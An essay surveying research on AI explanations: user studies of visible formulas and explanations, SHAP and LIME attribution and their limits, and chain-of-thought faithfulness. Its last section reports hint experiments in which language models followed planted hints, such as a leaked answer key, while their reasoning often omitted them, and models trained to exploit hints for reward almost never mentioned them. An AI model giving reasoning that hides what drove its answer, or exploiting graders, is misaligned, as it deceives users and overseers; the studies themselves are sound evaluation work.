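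### Pricing apartments with the formula in view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and maintenance fee, along with a price predicted by a model. For some people the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used all eight facts. Half of each group could see the model's formula.

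Both models were linear regressions, or weighted sums of their features. The researchers built them to predict matching prices for each apartment in the main comparisons, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the model looked.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. They then priced twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. A fifth group had no model and only gave estimates. The first ten of these twelve apartments were ordinary. The last had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The models predicted $1.5 million for it because they added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the apartment's size. With one bathroom, the two-feature model would have predicted about $800,000.

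People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at predicting the model's output. The average error in these predictions differed between groups by as much as $129,000. People who saw the two-feature formula also said they were slightly more confident in the model, but they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments than people who saw the eight-feature model with its formula hidden.

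On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's wrong price than people who couldn't. Those who saw the two-feature formula estimated $1.48 million on average. Another unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a real sale price, so the estimates could be checked against it. People with a model were less accurate than people without one, and those who could see the formula were less accurate still.

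The other three experiments changed the set-up to find out why.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of a visible formula on catching the three-bathroom mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before seeing the model | No difference found |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's output; half the people got a warning about odd apartments | Harmful without the warning, no difference found with it |

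Seeing the formula did modest harm. A randomly chosen person who saw it was closer to the wrong price than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 55% of the time in the first experiment, and about 60% of the time in the second and in the unwarned half of the fourth. These percentages are rough conversions of the published test statistics, and 50% would mean no effect.

Experiment 3 also used a finer measure of how far people follow advice. If u₁ is a person's first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's prediction, then:

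weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Someone who first guesses $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. On this measure too, people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one.

### Why a visible formula could hide a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's output were still on the screen when they gave their own prices. Those who knew the formula had correctly guessed that the model's price would be far too high. Those who didn't know it seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower, which may have pulled their own estimates down.

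The other reason is information overload. A person busy with a formula may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. In experiment 3, people had already looked at each apartment by itself, which would explain why the effect went away.

The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and showing people the formula still did harm, so anchoring on a guess can't fully explain the effect. A warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms led people to correct the price further, and with it those who saw the formula did as well as those who didn't. This fits the overload account. It also fits a slightly different account, in which people noticed the bathrooms but the formula gave them a reason to accept the price until the warning prompted them to reconsider. The data can't distinguish between the two because the researchers recorded people's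 answers, not what they looked at or how they reasoned.

The participants were also members of the public doing a short task. An estate agent would probably have found the third bathroom odd, whether or not they saw the formula.

### Explanations that persuade people of wrong answers

Many earlier studies had found that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the model alone often did better than the person and the model together. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone spotted them 87% of the time. In a task like that, anything that makes people agree with the model more often will raise their accuracy, and the best policy is to use the model alone.

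Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence level, and some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighting of the words or phrases in a review that supported the answer or a short written argument for the answer to a logic question.

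On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong.

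One of the researchers wrote explanations of the reviews, and these did no better than automatic ones, so poor explanations weren't obviously to blame. All the explanations of the logic questions were handwritten, including a supporting argument for each wrong answer. These arguments were plausible but had nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer, so that result shows the effect of persuasive text and doesn't show what a faithful explanation would have done. The apartment formula was perfectly faithful, though, and people still missed the mistake.

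Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, explanations raised people's accuracy by 5% over showing the AI's confidence alone. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that people relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

### Trust as a questionnaire measures it

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. Squaring that gives 0.04, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, which can't distinguish users who have learned when the system fails from users who simply like it.

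An explanation can get better trust ratings without making people's trust more appropriate. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports two user studies of predictive policing. In one, people gave "hybrid" explanations better trust ratings than other types. But in both studies, the type of explanation, or having none, made no difference to whether people's trust was appropriate.

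Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with help from AI. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, some learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and some got neither explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

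Whether that is good news depends on whether the ruling was right, which people's reactions to an imagined defeat can't show. Appeals are one way courts find their mistakes. The researchers traced 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust to people's feeling that the court had treated them with respect. That feeling is valuable in itself, but a courteous but false explanation might also produce it.

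### When people did tell right from wrong

Some recent experiments are more encouraging. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched after reading a written explanation.

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People with experience of AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| People without it | 76.7% | 73.3% |

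The experienced participants were more selective but also more stubborn, rejecting nearly half of the corrections they should have accepted. Experience was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference.

What the explanation contains seems to matter more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large controlled experiment on language models in which explanations alone made people rely more on correct and incorrect answers alike. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response cited sources, or when the explanation of a wrong answer contained inconsistencies. A reader can follow up a source and can notice a contradiction. Both give the reader something to check. (The second kind of help will disappear if models learn to write wrong explanations that hang together.)

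*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar split when people judged whether an AI's answers were true. Compared with having only a PDF to consult, an explanation written by a language model made people rely on the AI more, and retrieved passages made them rely on it less. Both saved time and neither reduced accuracy. Lower reliance isn't an improvement by itself, since people can also reject good answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence also tended to report relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and perhaps sceptical people are more likely to look for evidence.

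*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research that explains much of this. According to that research, explanations stop people from accepting wrong advice only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, a correct answer earned five cents and the AI was wrong 16% of the time, so even perfect checking would have earned a worker less than one extra cent per review, before the bonuses for high overall accuracy. The apartment formula didn't make checking easier, because it showed how the model had reached $1.5 million but not what one-bedroom apartments of that size usually sell for. A list of recent sales might have helped more.

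### The case for testing instead

If explanations often fail to help, perhaps users should ask for good tests instead. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) that for medical models, "judicious testing should be enough." Doctors routinely prescribe about 4,900 drugs without fully knowing how most of them work, he says, because randomised trials have shown that the drugs help. He adds that people who want to know whether it will rain tomorrow don't ask what causes the rain, as long as the forecast is right.

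Shah also thinks that explanations can do harm. One model that predicted deaths in hospital relied on facts such as a visit from a priest. Doctors who learn this may stop trusting the model, even though its predictions are accurate and would help them decide when to call the family. The article also reads too much into the apartment experiments when it suggests that a hidden formula may keep people on their guard. The effect didn't appear in the third experiment, and people who couldn't see the formula seem to have expected the model to handle the odd apartment sensibly, rather than being suspicious of it.

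Shah makes an exception for automated decisions that deny people loans, bail, housing or job interviews, arguing that the law should require a causal explanation to ensure these decisions are fair. Shah uses "causal" in two senses. Shah defines causal explainability as why a model's input led to its output, but illustrates it with cholesterol's role in causing heart attacks, which is a fact about the world rather than the model.

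The argument for testing is strongest when the test closely resembles the use. Weather forecasts are tested every day in the places where people rely on them, and the forecasts don't change the weather. Testing can also expose a bad model whose formula is secret, as it did with the first Epic sepsis model. Most models have been tested less thoroughly than drugs, though. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who get the drug, and the equivalent for a model would be the randomised trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend.

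Shah's example of the priest also counts against his argument. That model also used as a clue the fact that a patient's next of kin had taken over giving consent. In that case the family already knows, and an alert telling the doctor to call them comes too late to be much use. This problem is visible in the model's inputs but not in a record of nine correct predictions out of ten.

### What a test leaves out

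The main reply to Shah is that a test covers only the conditions tested. The apartment models were good by ordinary standards, explaining 82% of the variation in sale prices. The records contained no apartment on which both models made the same large mistake, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had to invent the three-bathroom apartment.

Suppose one apartment in 2,000 has a layout like that. A test on 1,000 sales then has a 61% chance of including none. If the test does include one, and the model overprices it by $700,000, the average error rises by only $700. The apartments sell for about $1.2 million, so anyone looking at the average would pass the model.

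The researchers found the weakness by reading the formula, which put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms when nothing else changed, and they invented an apartment to exploit it. Someone without the formula could try strange inputs until the model gave a silly answer, but eight features with ten possible values each make 100 million combinations. An invented apartment also has no sale price to compare with the model's answer, so the tester would have to recognise that the answer was silly.

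The researchers found the model's worst mistake by looking at the $350,000 weight, but seeing the same weight did not help participants catch it. The researchers were looking for errors, while the participants were trying to get through a list of apartments. The doctors who might have corrected the pneumonia model's graphs would have been in the researchers' position, reviewing a model before anyone used it. Most of the benefit of a readable model may come from this kind of review, well before a user sees a prediction.

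Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking users for their own estimate first, hiding the formula until they want it, and warning them about unusual cases. A second model could produce such warnings automatically by comparing each new case with past records, without explaining anything. But it would flag an apartment with an unusually long time on the market as readily as one with too many bathrooms, and users may stop reading warnings if too many are about harmless oddities. The people who wrote the experiment's warning knew which oddity to warn about because they had read the formula.

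## SHAP: what feature attribution can recover

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the apartment model's mistake by reading its formula. Nobody can review a large neural network that way. The usual substitute is feature attribution, which divides one prediction among the features, giving each a positive or negative credit. SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", is a widely used attribution method. Its general form only requires running the model on selected inputs, so it can also work on a model whose code is secret.

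### Dividing a prediction among features

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Imagine revealing the facts of a case one at a time. Each new fact moves the expected prediction up or down, and the feature gets credit for the movement. The size of the movement can depend on which facts came earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The credit for feature i is:

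φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. S contains |S| features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The credits add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that this is the only way to assign credits that add up like this, give nothing to missing features, and never fall for a feature when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But the proof takes v as given, and v is hard to define because most models can't run with some of their inputs left blank, so the missing values have to be filled in. One option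 is to draw them from past cases that match this one on the known features, which preserves the correlations in the data. The other is to draw them from all past cases, as if the features were independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP the first way and offered the second as an easier approximation.

LIME, an older method, makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the closest copies the most influence. The weights in that sum describe how the model behaves around this case, whereas SHAP compares the case with an average one. Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression like LIME's produces SHAP's credits if it weights the altered copies by a particular formula.

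SHAP is easiest to interpret when the model is already nearly readable. Caruana and colleagues' simpler pneumonia model adds up one curve per feature. If SHAP filled in missing features independently of the known ones, its credit for a feature would be the curve's value for the patient minus the curve's average. Those curves average zero, so SHAP would return exactly the values shown in the model's graphs.

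### Two barometers that always agree

The choice of filling matters most when features carry the same information. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example with two yes/no features that are always equal. These could be two barometers in the same hall whose needles always agree and both fall on half of all days. A model outputs 1, a storm warning, if the first needle has fallen and 0 if it hasn't. It doesn't use the second needle. Today both have fallen, so the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, so the SHAP values for the two needles must add up to the remaining 0.5.

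| Needles whose position is known | Expected output, filling in from correlations | Expected output, filling in independently |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With correlations, whichever needle comes first reveals the other, so it raises the expected output by 0.5 and the later one adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives:

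first needle: (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25
second needle: (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25

With independent filling, learning the second needle's position says nothing about the first, so the second never moves the expected output:

first needle: (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5
second needle: (0 + 0) / 2 = 0

The correlated version measures how much an observer can learn about the model's output from each needle, while the independent version measures how much the output depends on what someone types into each input. Janzing and colleagues argue for the independent version because a program's inputs cause its output, and a feature that the program ignores should get no credit. However, this version runs the model on impossible cases, such as one fallen needle and one steady one, and a model may behave strangely on cases unlike any it was trained on.

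In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think the choice between independent and correlated filling depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from a lending website, then set each applicant's features to their average values one by one, starting with the feature that had the most credit. The predicted risk fell much faster when the order came from independent filling. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and there correlated filling found more of the 40. However, only those 40 genes and random noise affected the simulated response. In real patients, a gene could get credit because something unmeasured affects both the gene and the response.

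The correlated version can credit a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues built a model of death rates that used waist size but not body mass index, and body mass index still got credit. This is misleading as an account of the model, but it could help an auditor notice that a lender's model relies on stand-ins for something it isn't supposed to use.

Neither version explains what causes storms. Pushing the first needle down triggers a warning, not a storm. The credits can also mislead about what triggers the warning. If a rod joins the two needles, pushing the second one also moves the first and sets off the warning, though the second needle's independent credit is zero. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that takes such links between features into account, but someone has to know about the rod and supply that information. That version still explains only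 the prediction. SHAP addresses a refused borrower's question "why did the system deny me credit" but not "why am I not credit-worthy", a distinction drawn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025).

### When a credit is no better than a guess

The borrower might also ask whether a slightly higher income would have raised their chance of approval. The sign of the credit SHAP assigns to income can give the wrong answer, as the table below shows. It lists the chance of approval under three made-up models that use only income, for a population in which the five incomes are equally common.

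| Monthly income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| €2,000 | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| €3,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| €4,000 | 55% | 40% | 50% |
| €5,000 | 55% | 40% | 30% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| SHAP credit for earning €3,000 | +10 points | +10 points | +10 points |

For someone earning €3,000, a raise to €4,000 helps under model A, hurts under model B and makes no difference under model C. The credit is the same in all three because it depends on the average over everyone, including people whose incomes are far from €3,000.

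Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over some comparison cases. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it credits each feature as if that feature's function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

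The theorem also needs a class of models flexible enough to behave in one way near the case and bend freely elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify, but linear models don't. Some of the comparison cases must also lie outside the range of values that the question is about. The questions are about how the output responds when a feature moves within that range, such as whether raising it helps or whether it matters at all. Under these conditions, any rule for turning credits into answers satisfies:

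specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are defined as they were for the sepsis alerts, except that the rule's "yes" replaces the alert. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

Both figures describe the worst model in the class, so the theorem doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong about every network. A bank is unlikely to end up with model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on real data, ten for each of eight datasets. They found the true answers by moving each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple slopes did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. *VARSHAP* (2025) proposes a more local variant of SHAP to reduce its dependence on distant cases.

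There is a much simpler way to answer the borrower: run the model again with an income of €4,000. Bilodeau and colleagues show that direct queries like this can settle a well-specified question. Suppose someone wants to know whether moving a feature within a range of width δ ever changes the output by at least ε, and the output can't change faster than L per unit. A test that tries n random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability:

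1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough to detect an effect 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially when several features can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries. A computer can often run that many, but the user first has to specify which features to change, how far to change them, and how big a change in the output matters. (A search for a counterfactual explanation uses the same kind of query.) The user also needs access to the model, which Rodríguez didn't have when he contested his COMPAS score.

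### Explanations that disagree

Users often run several attribution methods on the same prediction and hope the results match. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP. One test used a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk labels from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other.

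The amount of disagreement varied with the data. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their top words in the same position. On photographs divided into regions, LIME's and SHAP's rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they dealt with such conflicts. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

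Some of this disagreement is harmless. For example, if a linear model adds 5 points for every €1,000 of income and an applicant has exactly average income, SHAP gives income no credit because it doesn't set the applicant apart from the average. LIME gives income a positive weight because more income would raise the score. Both are right, but they answer different questions. So agreement between methods is poor evidence of accuracy, and a user who picks the more familiar method may get an answer to a question they didn't mean to ask.

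Recent results show the same pattern. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh in SHAP's list. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested what happens when a number such as age is grouped into bands before it goes into the model. SHAP's credits responded 3 to 14 times as strongly as LIME's, while LIME's varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's across repeated runs. Part of SHAP's response may come from its definition, since its credits have to add up to the new output, whereas the constant term in LIME's weighted sum can absorb a change in output.

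*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found more encouraging results when it compared explanations with how pairs of about equally accurate models responded to changes in their features. For both SHAP and LIME, about 14% of the pairs it could check broke the expected pattern, which suggests that both methods usually identify the most important features. This is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' poor results, because finding the most important features is easier than determining how the output responds to every feature.

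Retraining causes a different kind of disagreement. A model trained on the two barometers could rely on either needle and be equally accurate. SHAP would correctly credit whichever needle the model used, so its ranking could change after retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated like this, no ranking can match the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. The main step of the proof is that if two equally good models rely on the features in opposite orders, a ranking that matches each model has to change between them. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

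Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the credits over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between features that the data can't separate. That seems right for a scientist studying the data, but it is less suitable for a refused borrower, because the lender used only one model. The EU Court of Justice required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the procedure "actually applied" to its customer. If that procedure relied on income instead of a closely related debt ratio, the customer needs to know that, even though a retrained model might have relied on the debt ratio.

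Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that credits are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, and offer a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. A lender that published SHAP credits would at least have to say how it filled in missing features and which people it used for comparison.

### Shortcuts nobody thought to look for

The pneumonia team could have tested how asthma affected its neural network's predictions by running each patient through the network twice, once with asthma and once without. But the team also worried about patterns nobody had thought of, which this method can't test for. Attribution might do better here, since it scores every feature at once.

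Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with images. In one experiment they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who hadn't reached puberty. A network trained to judge the age of bones learned to rely on the tag. Other networks learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background. The researchers then drew attribution maps with four methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. (Researchers also use gradients inside language models.)

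On X-rays with the tag, the maps highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But for networks that did not use the tag, the similarity was still between 0.46 and 0.61, so a user could easily have concluded that a sound network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who saw no explanation gave a model with a shortcut a median of 4. Those who saw gradient maps gave it 3, whether or not they had been warned about possible shortcuts. Those who saw the maps without a warning gave a sound model 4, so the maps may have made them a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the flawed model. The only group to reject it, with a median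 of 2, had been warned and saw explanations that showed how much the model relied on named concepts, including the shortcuts.

These experiments didn't test SHAP or LIME. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Two later experiments help show when that is plausible. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), researchers added a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses. As they refined an attribution map for the resulting model step by step, the map shifted towards the circle. The circle was visible in the image they examined, and they knew what it was.

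*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a harder case, in which a model had learned to rely on an artificial patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. An attribution map of such a mistake can't highlight the patch, because it isn't in the image. Finding it requires looking at the training images.

Ordinary accuracy tests don't fill this gap. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test images often contain the same shortcuts as training images. The pneumonia records had the same problem. Attribution can still help with screening. A doctor who saw asthma lowering the predicted risk of one patient after another would have a reason to ask why. The doctor would then need direct queries to confirm that the model uses asthma this way, and knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma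 to explain it.

### Two programs with the same outputs

Even unlimited queries leave something out. Suppose two programs forecast storms from the original barometer, whose needle fell on 200 days in 1,000. The first program stores two numbers, 0.725 for a fallen needle and 0.069 for a steady one. The second estimates the chance that air pressure is low, which is 0.9 when the needle has fallen and 0.025 when it hasn't. It then applies the storm rates of 0.8 for low pressure and 0.05 otherwise. For a fallen needle, this is the sum from the first section, which gives 0.725. For a steady needle, it is:

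0.025 × 0.8 + 0.975 × 0.05 = 0.069

The programs give the same output for every possible input. SHAP compares outputs, so on a day when the needle falls, it assigns the needle 0.725 − 0.20 = 0.525 in both programs. Any method that uses only inputs and outputs, including LIME, gets identical data from both programs and so can't distinguish them.

Yet only the second program has a step that stands for air pressure, and only its owner has a number to change after moving to a country where low pressure brings fewer storms. They can replace the 0.8 and keep the rest, as long as the needle still tracks pressure in the same way.

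Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, are more optimistic about what outside access can reveal. They estimate the causal effect of each input on a model's output from inputs and outputs alone, and conjecture that enough of these can recover any causal attribution available from a causal diagram equivalent to the model. The conjecture is plausible for the effects of inputs on outputs, which are the same in both storm programs, but it doesn't extend to the steps in between.

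Someone who has only past records can tell even less. The model that uses the first of the two matching barometers and the model that uses the second agree on every recorded day, so a user can separate them only by entering barometer readings that disagree. Developers can also deliberately build models that mislead SHAP and LIME, according to research cited in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026). But even when nobody is hiding anything, the only way to learn which of the two storm programs contains the pressure step is to read their code.

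## Language models' written reasons

Nobody can read a large language model's code the way an owner could read the two storm programs, but anyone can ask the model for its reasons. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A doctor or a refused borrower could take this text as the explanation they need. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that it is a mistake to treat chains of thought as a way to make models interpretable. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought did so, as did 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

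### Why the text need not match the computation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each through a long series of calculations on all the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in text that people wrote, then reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Neither stage compares the model's stated reasons with the calculations behind its answer. Training reinforces a reason if it is what a person would probably write at that point, or if a rewarded answer followed it.

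The reasons people give in writing are mostly about the subject. Medical texts justify a diagnosis of thyroid disease by citing hormone levels, so a model trained on them will tend to do the same. A doctor can check that reason, and it may be medically correct, but it is a poor explanation of the model's answer if something else in the prompt determined it.

A chain of thought has one advantage over the post-hoc explanations in earlier sections. The reasoning becomes part of the model's input as it is written, so it affects what comes next. Similarly, a student who multiplies two numbers on paper relies on the figures already written down. But the written steps won't show that the student glanced at a neighbour's answer and worked towards it.

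### The hint test

Researchers look for such glances with a simple experiment. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces it to Miles Turpin and colleagues, whose *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) planted cues in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. The usual version now has four steps:

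1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) to test two reasoning models, which developers train by reward to write long chains of thought. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so greater detail did not indicate a complete explanation. Models that learned in further training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

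Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Switches to the hinted answer | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
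| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and it changed few answers. Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the switches. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size predicted almost none of the difference. The two hints that apply social pressure were acknowledged least often. This is a problem for people who use a model as an adviser, because they often mention what they or an expert already think.

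These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, also tested DeepSeek-R1, so there are four figures for the same model:

| Measurement | DeepSeek-R1's rate |
|---|---|
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young, with a keyword search and three other judges for unclear cases | 94.8% |

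Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, which probably made them easier to mention, and the model may have changed between the tests. But the last two rows cover the same answers, scored by two methods. The keyword search counted any chain that mentioned what the professor believed, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on it. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 97.3% and 53.9% across all the models. A single rate from a hint test is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust a model's reasons. Comparisons within one test are more useful, such as Chua and Evans's finding that an ordinary DeepSeek model described the cue's influence only 7% of the time.

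Some of the apparent omissions may also not be real omissions. When a model's answer is uncertain, it may change by chance, and then there is no influence to mention.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a deeper objection, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because every explanation leaves things out and an incomplete one isn't necessarily false. A lender's explanation, for example, can omit the applicant's postcode if the postcode made no difference. But the hint test counts only cases in which the answer changed to match the hint. Except where the answer switched by chance, the omitted hint caused the change, and a user who doesn't know about it can't tell when to ignore the answer.

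Planted hints are also artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a different plausible argument each time. Reasoning models again did better than others, though not perfectly.

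### Tasks too hard to do silently

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the evaluation group METR replied to the early results by pointing out that the usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. If a model has to work out what a hint means, that work should appear in its written reasoning.

METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake record of a software change that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. METR attached the clues to mathematics problems that the models had failed on all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, which made lucky guesses unlikely. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to decipher the clue. Only three of these runs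 plausibly contained neither the model's steps nor a mention of the clue.

METR's standard was looser than the one in the hint test. If the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model passes METR's test if it writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7, because it shows every step even though the source it gives is false. The models didn't reliably meet the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, even when the clue was difficult.

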